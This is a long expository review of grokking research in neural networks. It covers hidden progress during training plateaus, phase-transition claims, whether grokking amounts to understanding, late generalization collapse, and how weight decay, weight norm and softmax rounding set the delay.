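More recently, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found hidden progress with a method that does not require knowing the circuit. They trained small networks on sums modulo 31. The networks had one hidden layer, a set of units between the input and the output. One can think of what these units respond to as the network's features, which the output layer turns into scores. At intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the current features, using only the training sums. They never put this layer into the network and used it only to test whether the features were already good enough to generalize.

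The network's features could be used to solve unseen sums well before the network itself generalized. In all 20 runs, a new output layer on those features reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen sums by step 6,500, while the network's own output layer reached it between steps 9,631 and 11,665. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the share of variation in the features that depended only on a + b grew from about 2 percent to about 12 percent. Over the same period, the training loss varied by less than 8 percent and training accuracy stayed perfect. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan had chosen this period before they started the runs, so they could not have picked it to fit the result.

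Their training method somewhat favours this outcome, because each step has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving even when the loss is flat. That movement need not be useful, but here it was. The order of events was different in the 30 transformers they trained, where the refitted output layer passed 50 percent accuracy later than the network's own, typically by 500 to 1,200 steps. Features therefore do not always improve before the answers do, or at least this test does not always detect it.

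*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyses a theoretical model simple enough to solve mathematically. It distinguishes between an early fit that relies on irrelevant features, the learning of the relevant feature, and the delayed generalization. It also finds that factors such as the starting weights, the sample size or weight decay can produce similar-looking learning curves through different mechanisms. If so, the shape of an accuracy curve is weak evidence of what is happening inside the network.

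Something similar may happen in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 percent accuracy first on test items whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text, and later on the other items. During the delay, the models came to assign much higher probabilities to the key phrases they had not seen.

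This is weaker evidence of hidden progress than the results on modular addition, because accuracy on the unseen phrases was rising at the same time. Muckatira and colleagues also selected grammatical patterns for which they could measure a transition. A direction in the models' internal activity separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better after the transition than before it. This fits an internal change that accompanies generalization at least as well as one that precedes it.

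### A task with little advance warning

The gradual account fits some tasks much better than others. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to classify pairs of numbers from 0 to 47 as either both even or both odd, or one of each. The correct answers form a checkerboard when written in a 48 by 48 table. Restricted loss for this task uses only the checkerboard part of the network's output, just as Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies.

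By two of Lin and Wang's measures, the solution hardly existed before the network generalized. In the four runs they checked, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau of at least 5,000 epochs, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary validation loss did. The share of the last hidden layer's activity that followed the checkerboard pattern also stayed near zero until around the time of generalization.

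Lin and Wang did find an earlier change of another kind. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs at various points on the plateau, then restored it and recorded when the network generalized. Early in the plateau, these pulses shifted the time of generalization inconsistently. Later, raising weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner, lowering it reliably delayed generalization, and larger pulses had larger effects. This pattern was present roughly 4,000 epochs before accuracy reached 90 percent. The network's state had evidently changed during the plateau, but nobody has shown that the change was a growing circuit.

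Lin and Wang's selection of runs shows how a collection of published curves can make sudden jumps look more typical than they are. Of their 1,000 runs on the even-or-odd task, 177 ended with at least 95 percent validation accuracy. Only 105 of these had both a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs and a quick rise, defined as going from 55 to 75 percent in under 1,000 epochs. They analysed the first 30. Sudden jumps are typical on some tasks, though. For modular addition, all 16 runs grokked clearly, so no screening was needed.

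### The case for calling the final change fast

One can accept all of the evidence for hidden progress and still argue that the last stage is fast. Nanda and colleagues themselves provide much of the support for this view. In their abstract, they describe grokking as gradual growth "rather than being a sudden shift", but in an appendix they write of an "abrupt shift" and treat rapid change as one of the ingredients of grokking.

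They suggest that a circuit may speed up as it forms because its parts are useful only in combination. While all the parts are rough, improving one of them barely lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As each part gets better, improving the others lowers the loss more, and growth accelerates. For example, a circuit that starts at a thousandth of its final strength and doubles every 1,000 epochs takes about 10,000 epochs to reach full strength. It grows throughout the plateau, but half of the growth happens in the last 1,000 epochs.

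Some of their other experiments support this. They trained small transformers on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, with new random examples at every step, so the networks rarely saw an example twice and could not rely on memorization. Training and validation losses coincided, so there was no grokking, but the loss still fell sharply at one point in training. A rapid drop therefore does not require a memorized solution that first hides the progress and then disappears.

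Some internal quantities also changed quickly in the main addition run. The total size of the weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and then sharply during cleanup, when the weights also concentrated rapidly on the key frequencies. But cleanup still lasted 4,600 epochs, more than half as long as the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation before it.

Researchers often make the stronger claim that grokking is a phase transition, like water freezing. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a steep curve measured at only one system size cannot establish this. In physics, the test is whether the change becomes sharper as the system gets larger. They applied this test to modular addition, treating the modulus as the system's size. They trained networks on different fractions of the sums and compared how strongly each network's internal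 activity was concentrated in a few patterns at the end of training.

The result favours a real transition. As the modulus grew, the change from diffuse to concentrated activity became sharper and settled at a training fraction of about 0.4. The fluctuations between runs also kept growing with the modulus, whereas they would have levelled off if the change were smooth. Bi and colleagues could not determine what type of transition it is.

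This sharpness concerns the amount of data, though, not time. A network with slightly too little data ends up in a very different state from one with slightly more, but this doesn't show that any one network changes state quickly. Slow training might even explain part of the boundary. Bi and colleagues stopped training at 40,000 steps, and Power and colleagues had found that the time to generalize grows very steeply as the training fraction falls, so some networks just below the boundary may not have trained long enough to generalize.

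### Which quantities are sudden

In modular addition, the task that researchers have studied most closely, validation accuracy and validation loss change suddenly only in comparison with the wait beforehand. The circuit that produces the correct answers grows gradually over thousands of epochs while the network's answers to unseen sums stay poor, although the circuit's growth may well speed up towards the end. "Grokking" in this case therefore does not mean that the network finds the solution all at once.

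In the division run by Power and colleagues, accuracy probably took longer to rise than it had taken to start rising, so the run is a poor example of suddenness even if one looks only at accuracy. The even-or-odd task comes closest to the popular picture, since the correct answers and the measurable signs of the solution both appear late and close together. But only about one run in ten on that task had the long plateau and quick rise that people associate with the name "grokking".

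## Whether grokking is understanding

A reader who takes the name "grokking" literally might argue as follows:

1. After grokking, the network gives the right answer in every case, including those it never trained on.
2. Only something that has the rule could do this.
3. To have the rule is to understand.

The argument that grokking is understanding is strongest for the small transformers that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, and weaker for other models with the same accuracy curve.

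### The case for the name

There are 12,769 sums modulo 113, so a network that trains on 30 percent of them leaves out about 8,900. A lookup table that guessed at those would get about 80 right. The network gets nearly all of them right, so something in it must connect the sums it trained on with the rest. For modular addition, we know this is a circuit that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

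Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue philosophically for calling this understanding. They start from the idea, common in the theory of knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They contrast this with Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in a huge table. A model reaches what they call "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. They cite grokking as an early sign that training can produce this kind of understanding, and point to research in which networks became less complex as they began to generalize.

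The modular-addition network easily meets this standard, since one computation replaces thousands of separate answers. Beckmann and Queloz also discuss a stricter requirement, that an internal feature must help cause the behaviour and not just accompany it. The network meets this too, because it performed worse when Nanda and colleagues deleted the circuit's frequencies from its output.

### What "every case" covers

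The first premise is true only of a small, closed set of cases. The network has one symbol for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 200, so it cannot take 200 + 5 as an input. It also cannot take a request to add modulo 112, or to find which number added to 110 makes 2. A person who understood addition modulo 113 could do all of these. The unseen sums are also not very new, because with 30 percent of the sums in training, each number appears as the first term of about 34 of them, and only the pair is unfamiliar.

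Beckmann and Queloz describe understanding as what lets an agent cope with novel circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different. The network can do the first to a small extent but, as far as anyone can test, cannot do the second at all.

It is also unclear whether the network has learned *the* rule, since different procedures can give the same answers. A person adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more, whereas the network rotates points around circles. Other researchers, whom Gning and Dohmatob cite, found that changing the architecture or the starting weights can produce qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums. Correct answers to unseen sums are therefore good evidence that the network has learned some general procedure, but weak evidence about which one.

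None of this defeats the argument. A pocket calculator certainly adds, even though it too has a limited range and an unfamiliar method. But few people would say it understands addition, which is already a problem for the third premise.

### Linear models that grok

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) challenged the argument in *Grokking in Linear Estimators: A Solvable Model that Groks without Understanding* by showing that grokking occurs in a linear model, where there is nothing to understand.

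The "teacher" in the model is a list of random weights. It multiplies each input number by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. The student has the same form but starts from different random weights, and trains to match the teacher's outputs. This is essentially a one-weight network extended to many inputs, with no hidden layer in which a circuit could form.

The delay comes from the training sample. Some combinations of the inputs happen to vary a lot across the training examples, and others hardly vary. If the student's weights are wrong for a combination that hardly varies, the error adds little to the training loss, so gradient steps correct it slowly. New examples vary equally in all combinations, so the error adds its full amount to the loss on them. The loss on new examples therefore falls later than the training loss.

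The jump comes from how Levi and colleagues define accuracy. They count an output as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. If the average squared error is L, the accuracy is erf(√(ε/2L)), where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. Accuracy reaches 95 percent when L falls to a quarter of ε.

With 1,000 inputs, about 1,100 training examples, a learning rate of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.001, training accuracy reaches 95 percent after about 2,400 steps, according to the formulas. The table shows how the student does on new examples after that.

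| Step | Loss on new examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.022 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 23,000 | 0.00025 | 95% |

The loss falls by a factor of about nine between the first two rows and about ten between the last two. The student's weights get closer to the teacher's throughout, and a different threshold would change when accuracy rises. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and does not mark a transition from memorization to understanding.

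This explanation does not apply to modular addition, where the loss on unseen sums stays high during the wait instead of falling smoothly. Levi and colleagues call the direct link between loss and accuracy a peculiarity of their model. Saying that the student lacks the rule is also not quite right, because by the end it has very nearly the teacher's weights, and those weights are the rule. The model is still a counterexample to the idea that a late rise in accuracy must mark the moment when a network goes from not having a rule to having one. But if having the rule is enough for understanding, as the third premise says, then a weighted sum understands, and most people would probably rather give up the premise than accept that.

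*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) shows that the delay also occurs in a linear classifier, which sorts points into two classes by drawing a straight boundary between them. Accuracy has its ordinary meaning for a classifier, so this result avoids the possible objection that accuracy is an odd measure for a model that predicts a number.

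In their account, the training examples closest to the boundary gradually come to dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these than the other, they push the boundary away from its correct position. The displacement equals a constant term divided by the size of the weights. The constant term levels off while the weights keep growing, so the boundary drifts back. But the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the displacement means roughly squaring the number of steps, for instance from 1,000 to 1,000,000. This slow drift produces the late improvement on unseen points, and it would be strange to call it an insight.

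*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports similar curves in Gaussian processes, which predict a new case from its similarity to the training cases. Training such a model can involve adjusting only a few numbers, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance. Validation accuracy rose well after training accuracy, though in one of the two tasks it did not reach 100 percent.

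They also got linear regression to grok, but only in a contrived setting. They used two training examples, each with one useful input and three useless ones. Each useless input started with a weight of 0.9, and the useful one with 0.0005. This is good evidence that grokking can happen without a neural network, but not that it is common. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) has since proved that it can happen in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

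### A rule that is there but outweighed

Zhao describes a grokking network as one that eventually "discovers a rule", but in the theoretical model by Gning and Dohmatob, there is nothing to discover. Every example belongs to class +1 or −1. One input equals the class multiplied by a small number, so its sign always gives the right answer. The other inputs are random noise.

The model's output has two parts. The useful input contributes θ times the correct class, where θ measures how heavily the model relies on that input. The useless inputs have a list of weights w and contribute noise whose typical size is ‖w‖, the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The answer is wrong only if the noise points the wrong way and is larger than θ. Test accuracy is therefore

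Φ(θ / ‖w‖),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Useless inputs can still help fit the training examples, because some combination of hundreds of random inputs happens to match the classes. Training quickly finds that combination and uses it to fit whatever the useful input does not yet explain. Since the useful input explains a share θ, the weights on the useless inputs cover the remaining 1 − θ and shrink in proportion to it as θ slowly grows.

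The table gives test accuracy for two starting lengths of w. With 400 training examples, a length of 1 corresponds to about 200 useless inputs and a length of 3 to about 360, the number in some of Gning and Dohmatob's experiments.

| θ | Test accuracy, ‖w‖ starts at 1 | Test accuracy, ‖w‖ starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 78% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

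Training accuracy is high long before this. Even with θ close to zero, the noise weights should fit about 84 percent of the training examples when there are 200 useless inputs, and about 99.9 percent when there are 360. With 360, the model therefore shows typical grokking.

Suppose someone deletes the noise weights when θ is 0.1. The output is then 0.1 times the correct class, which always has the right sign, so accuracy goes from 51 to 100 percent at once. The rule was already there, but test accuracy was low because the noise outweighed it. The rise in accuracy shows only that the balance between the rule and the noise changed.

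Conversely, a model can rely on the right rule as much as possible and still make mistakes. If there are almost as many useless inputs as training examples and weight decay is strong enough, θ approaches its maximum of 1 while ‖w‖ settles at a positive value. If that value is 1, test accuracy stops at 84 percent.

Gning and Dohmatob say explicitly that they give the model its useful feature and do not address how it would find it. The modular-addition network starts with 113 arbitrary symbols and has to build the angles itself, so "discovers" is a fair description of what it does. But the two models' curves look alike, so one has to check, as Zhao advises, whether the internal mechanism changed.

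### Generalization that goes away again

We would expect understanding to last, at least while the network keeps training on the same examples. According to Beckmann and Queloz, grokking came to light because a researcher went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) continued a run far longer than usual, and the network largely lost its ability to generalize. They call this loss anti-grokking.

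Their three-layer network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. They trained it without weight decay for 10 million steps in batches of 200 images, or 2 million passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. In a comparison run with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then stayed steady.

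Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Its average test accuracy was 97 percent in the grokking phase and 68 percent in the later one. They write in the abstract that accuracy in both settings "collapses back to chance", which overstates the result, since chance is 10 percent for digits and under 1 percent for the sums. The training data never changed, which distinguishes anti-grokking from "ungrokking", a loss of generalization after a switch to a smaller training set.

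These results have appeared in more than one run. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, repeated the digit experiment ten times and added a third setting, a transformer in the style of GPT-2. Another group, in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), found late collapse with Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into weight changes. All nine setups for addition modulo 113 grokked and later lost their generalization. Four of five runs with AdamW, a more established method, did the same, and accuracy fell as low as 28 percent.

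Whether a collapsed network has lost its understanding depends partly on what is left inside it. Prakash and Martin compared three saved copies of the addition network, one from before grokking that got 13 percent of the test sums right, one from its peak that got 100 percent, and one from the collapse that got 60 percent. In all three copies, the same three frequencies dominated the network's scores, and the correct answer had the highest score when averaged over all sums. But the network's representation of the individual numbers had changed. The three frequencies made up about 89 percent of the variation in that representation at the peak and about 12 percent after the collapse.

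Prakash and Martin describe the collapse in the addition network as "catastrophic forgetting", but their measurements fit interference at least as well. The Muon experiments also suggest interference, since the circuits for the task survived the collapse and other components masked them. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, this would correspond to θ staying high while ‖w‖ grew. With θ at 0.9, a rise in ‖w‖ from 0.1 to 2 would lower accuracy from nearly 100 to 67 percent. This is only an analogy, because nothing in that model makes the noise weights grow back.

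Correlation traps, as Prakash and Martin call them, are further evidence for interference. These are unusually strong patterns in a layer's weights that survive random shuffling of the weights, typically because a few weights have become enormous. The traps appeared at about the time test accuracy fell, and suppressing them improved generalization more than an equally large edit to the network's biggest weights did. If the network had simply lost what it had learned, suppressing the traps should not have helped.

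The digit network is a less clear case, because nobody has identified a rule that it follows. When the network was at its peak, the strongest pattern in its first layer was a smooth ring. After the collapse, it looked like an 8. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had begun to memorize typical training images, and in this case a general pattern may have given way to a more specific one.

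A tired accountant who gets a third of her sums wrong still understands addition, and one could say the same of the collapsed addition network. But this defence makes understanding depend on what is inside the network rather than on how well it answers, so the jump in accuracy that gave grokking its name is no longer evidence of understanding by itself.

### Three senses of understanding

Separating three senses of "understand" resolves much of the disagreement. The weakest is getting all the cases right. A stronger one is getting them right by using a general rule. The strongest is Heinlein's, in which whoever groks a thing merges with it.

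| Model | Right in all cases? | Computes by a general rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers on modular addition, after grokking | Nearly, within the 113 numbers | Yes, on strong evidence |
| The same kind of network after a late collapse | No | Probably, with heavy interference |
| Linear model of Levi and colleagues | Yes, to within the error threshold | Yes, but it could not compute in any other way |
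| Model of Gning and Dohmatob | Nearly, if weight decay is weak enough | Yes, even while test accuracy is near chance |
| Digit networks | No, even at their best | Unknown |

An accuracy curve is evidence of understanding only in the weakest sense. Showing that a network has learned a rule requires examining its internals, as Nanda and colleagues did. Even then, a rule is better evidence of understanding in some models than in others. The addition network could have kept using memorized answers, but it built a procedure that replaced them. The linear model of Levi and colleagues never had both options, which is a good reason to say that the addition network comes closer to understanding, even though both end up with a rule.

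Whether this procedure counts as understanding depends largely on what the word means, and people can disagree about that while agreeing on what happens inside the network. Those who agree with Beckmann and Queloz that understanding consists in connecting facts can say that the network understands modular addition, within its 113 numbers. Others will say it doesn't, because they expect understanding to include using the rule for a new purpose, such as finding a missing term. Programmers' modest sense of "grok" would fit the network on either view.

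No experiment gives evidence that any of these models groks in Heinlein's sense, and it is hard to see how measuring accuracy or mapping a circuit could. The addition network has no access to anything that its numbers might be used to count.

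## What sets the delay in grokking

The usual explanation of the delay in grokking is that a network slowly forms a circuit for the general rule while it still relies on memorized answers, and weight decay gradually shifts it to using the circuit. Experiments support this explanation well for small networks that learn modular addition with weight decay. The explanation does not cover the best-known grokking curve, which Power and colleagues produced without weight decay.

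### Why weight decay favours the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed version of this explanation. A memorized solution and a general one both get every training example right, but the training loss can still fall. The network gives each possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's lead over the others grows. Larger weights produce larger leads, so reducing the loss favors larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces a large lead with a small weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

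Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 10 to produce a certain lead and the general circuit needs a norm of 5. Weight decay acts roughly like a penalty proportional to the squared norm, so the same lead incurs a penalty of 100 units with the memorizing circuit and 25 with the general one. A network that has already memorized everything can therefore reduce its penalty, while keeping the same lead, by shifting to the general circuit. If each circuit's lead is proportional to its norm, the penalty is lowest when the memorizing circuit supplies 20 percent of the lead and the general circuit supplies 80 percent, for a total of 4 + 16 = 20. If doubling a circuit's weights quadruples its lead, as in some deeper networks, the penalty is lowest when the general circuit supplies all of it.

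This difference in efficiency produces a delay only if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that replaced real circuits with two lookup tables of adjustable strength, one with the right answers to unseen examples and one with wrong answers. The simulation produced a grokking curve when the table with the right answers was more efficient but slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, the loss on unseen examples never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, that loss fell along with the training loss.

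The slow learning was an assumption in the simulation. Varma and colleagues list as an open question why general circuits develop more slowly in real networks. Their theory therefore explains which solution a network ends up with much better than how long this takes.

### Critical dataset size and ungrokking

Memorizing requires a larger weight norm with each additional training example, whereas a rule requires the same norm however many examples it covers. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two norms are equal. For illustration, if memorizing requires one unit of norm per 60 sums and the rule always requires 25 units, they are equal at 1,500 sums. Below that size, weight decay favours memorizing.

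Varma and colleagues tested the two halves of this argument separately on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorized. They trained others on large datasets so that they would rely almost entirely on the rule, and checked that over 95 percent of the scores came from the rotation circuit. At a given level of confidence, the weight norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but not in the rule-based ones. Results varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the rule-based ones.

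The theory also predicted an effect that Varma and colleagues named ungrokking, which nobody had reported before as far as they knew. If a network has learned the rule from a large dataset and then continues training on a small part of it, weight decay should push the network back to memorizing. They trained networks on all the sums until they got every sum right, then continued training on subsets of various sizes. Accuracy on the removed sums stayed high for larger subsets and fell to nearly zero for smaller ones, with a sharp boundary in between. The boundary was at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this too, because changing the strength multiplies the penalties for memorizing and for using the rule by the same factor.

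Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both solutions, though the theory does not strictly require this. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums (12 to 16 percent of the total), at least six ended this way. Their accuracy rose late and stopped partway, at 83 percent in one example. Nanda and colleagues had seen no generalization within 40,000 epochs when training on 10 or 20 percent of the sums. But some of the 200 runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully, so at least some failures to grok in this range are probably very long delays.

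These results are impressive because a theory invented to fit the known curves could easily have failed such tests. But ungrokking is evidence about where training ends up, and it doesn't explain why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks towards the critical size. Varma and colleagues also leave that question open.

### Weight norm as the cause of the delay

An earlier theory, *Omnigrok*, addresses the delay more directly and considers only the weight norm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks at various fixed norms and plotted the losses. The training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and flat near zero at larger ones. The loss on unseen examples is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a large norm can quickly fit the training data, but the flat training loss then provides almost no gradient to change the weights further.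 Only something like weight decay slowly reduces the norm to the level at which the network generalizes.

If weight decay shrinks the norm of a network's weights by a fraction γ per step, the norm takes about ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps to fall from its starting value w₀ to a target w_c, so halving the decay doubles the number of steps. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another and found that the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

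Networks that learn to recognize handwritten digits do not normally grok, but Liu and colleagues made one do so by enlarging its starting weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Larger starting weights also delayed generalization on film reviews, though less dramatically. On an arithmetic task, holding the norm of the weights at a small value throughout training almost eliminated the delay.

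In one experiment, a network that predicts a property of molecules started with weights three times the standard size and had no weight decay. Its loss on unseen molecules still dropped sharply and late, at around step 10,000. Liu and colleagues infer that training itself acted as a form of regularization.

### How many steps the delay takes

In 2026, researchers derived more precise formulas for the inverse relationship between weight decay and the delay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) gives one for models whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. For example, suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct output is 3x₁, and x₂ happens to be zero in every training example. Training quickly brings w₁ close to 3. Because w₂ has no effect on any training prediction, only weight decay shrinks it. If w₂ starts at 1, the model is wrong about new examples in which x₂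 is not zero until w₂ has decayed close to zero.

How fast w₂ shrinks also depends on momentum, a common addition to gradient steps that carries over a fraction β of each movement into the next step. A single push then adds up to 1 + β + β² + …, or 1/(1 − β), times its original size. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, w₂ therefore loses about ηλ/(1 − β) of its size per step. The number of steps it takes to shrink to about 37 percent is

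(1 − β)/(ηλ).

With β = 0.9 and η = 0.001, this is 100 steps at λ = 1 and 10,000 steps at λ = 0.01. Shrinking w₂ to a hundredth of its starting value takes 4.6 times as long, or 460 and 46,000 steps. The formula is an approximation for weak decay, and the exact figure at λ = 1 is about 89 steps instead of 100.

Kim assumes that the loss is squared error, that gradients are computed from the whole training set, and that the decay is part of the gradient, so that momentum amplifies it. If each step instead shrinks the weights directly, as in most of Power and colleagues' experiments, momentum doesn't amplify the decay and the timescale is 1/(ηλ), ten times as long in the example. Kim does not analyse optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam and its variant AdamW, which are standard in research on grokking.

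The formula worked surprisingly well outside these assumptions. Kim trained a small nonlinear network on addition modulo 17 with 27 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. Among the runs that reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen sums in the time allowed, the number of steps needed to get there was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). All runs used the same starting weights and training sums, so it is unclear how general the result is. In one run that Kim examined more closely, the loss on unseen sums fell at about three quarters of the predicted rate. The weights classed as slow under the theory shrank several times more slowly than that, a sign that the network was still changing its features. Kim says the theory does not explain how features form, why accuracy jumps or why grokking can happen without weight decay.

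Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a similar law in terms of the weight norm. The delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norm after memorizing and the squared norm after generalizing. This ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in their experiments. Because of the logarithm, the delay should be only about two thirds longer at the largest ratio than at the smallest. Across 293 runs, the delay varied with weight decay, learning rate and the norm ratio much as the law predicts. As soon as a network had memorized its data, Truong and colleagues could also forecast the delay with an average error of 35 percent.

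The inverse relationship is not exact everywhere. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) found that raising weight decay (λ) from 0.1 to 2 shortened the delay from 1,090 epochs to 83, a thirteenfold reduction where the law would give twentyfold. Weight decay speeds up grokking only within a range. Below about 0.016, networks rarely grokked within the training time, and at 10 they collapsed.

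### Holding the weight norm fixed

This evidence does not settle whether the shrinking norm causes generalization or merely accompanies it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as unclear. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by controlling the norm directly. They first trained small networks normally, with weight decay, on addition modulo 59 and found that the norm was close to 54.6 whenever the networks generalized. They then repeated the runs and, starting at a point after memorization, rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

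The table gives the median number of steps before the networks got 90 percent of unseen sums right.

| Norm, relative to 54.6 | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,492 | 587 |
| 100% | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 115% | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 130% | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalized at every norm, so they did not have to reach a norm of 54.6 first. But holding the norm 10 percent higher roughly doubled the delay over most of the range. At 130 percent and the lower learning rate, no network had generalized by step 20,000, which Truong and colleagues had mistaken in an earlier report for a complete block on generalization. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

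A high weight norm probably does more than mimic a low learning rate by making each step smaller relative to the weights. In the table, raising the norm from 85 to 130 percent reduces the relative size of a step by about a third, yet it made the wait 19 times as long at the lower learning rate. An eightfold change in the learning rate itself changed the wait by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

The effect of the weight norm depends on the architecture and the task. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network to a standard size, so the size of the weights before it hardly matters. In one such transformer, holding parts of the weights at a fixed norm had only weak effects. Without layer normalization, the effect of the norm was even steeper than in the table. When the task was instead to determine whether a few relevant bits in a string contain an odd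 number of 1s, a high norm caused no more delay than weak weight decay did.

In Truong and colleagues' experiment, signs of the rotation circuit grew stronger as the norm fell. But the experiment changed only the norm, and they describe the link between the two as one of timing. They showed that the norm controls when these networks generalize, but not that a falling norm makes the circuit form.

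### The 2022 curve had no weight decay

The 2022 division run eventually generalized, although Power and colleagues state in their appendix that it had no weight decay. Something besides weight decay must therefore also move a network towards the general solution, since the delay would otherwise have been infinite.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" treated weight decay mainly as an aid to generalization. In its comparison of training methods on a task involving rearrangements of five objects, weight decay more than halved the amount of data networks needed to generalize, compared with most of the alternatives. Some networks generalized without it when they had enough data.

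Varma and colleagues call their explanation "incomplete" because grokking can happen without weight decay, which they consider its biggest limitation. They suspect that gradient descent is inherently biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this bias. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay but still possible. Their guess is reasonable, but their experiments do not test it.

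### When the loss rounds to zero

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found a different reason why networks without weight decay often fail to grok, related to how computers round numbers.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. With two possible answers, doubling the correct one's lead from 5 points to 10 raises its probability from 99.3 percent to 99.995 percent. The scaling doesn't change the network's answers, including its wrong answers to unseen examples. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. They found that soon after the network fits its training data, training consists largely of such scaling, especially in the last layer.

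Eventually the lead gets too large for the computer's arithmetic. Calculating a probability involves adding up an exponential term for each answer. With a lead of 17 points, the wrong answer's term is about 0.00000004 times as large as the correct answer's, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sum as if that term were zero. The probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The example then stops pushing the correct answer's score up, and if this happens to enough examples, the network stops learning anything useful. Prieto and colleagues call this problem softmax collapse, after the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities.

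Changing only the precision of the arithmetic showed that the rounding matters. Without weight decay, some networks started to generalize and then stopped when the collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, which can handle leads of more than 30 points, the collapse began later and the networks got further. With smaller training sets, the collapse came before any progress on unseen sums, which looks exactly like a failure to grok.

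A stronger test replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. It turns a score x into x + 1 if x is zero or more, and into 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. With this change, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without regularization, in a setup where they had otherwise stayed at chance. Their weight norm increased considerably as they grokked, so grokking does not require the norm to fall.

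Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing the optimizer to ignore the part of each gradient that only makes the existing weights larger or smaller. If the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, 0), the ignored part is (0.36, 0.48), and the optimizer uses the remaining (0.64, −0.48). In one of their tests, a network trained this way got all unseen examples right within 400 steps, without weight decay and without first overfitting.

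On this account, the scaling causes the delay, and weight decay is one way to end it because it counteracts the scaling. At first, growing the scores lowers the loss so much that weight decay cannot stop the growth. Later the two effects balance, and only changes that alter the network's answers can further lower the sum of the loss and the weight penalty.

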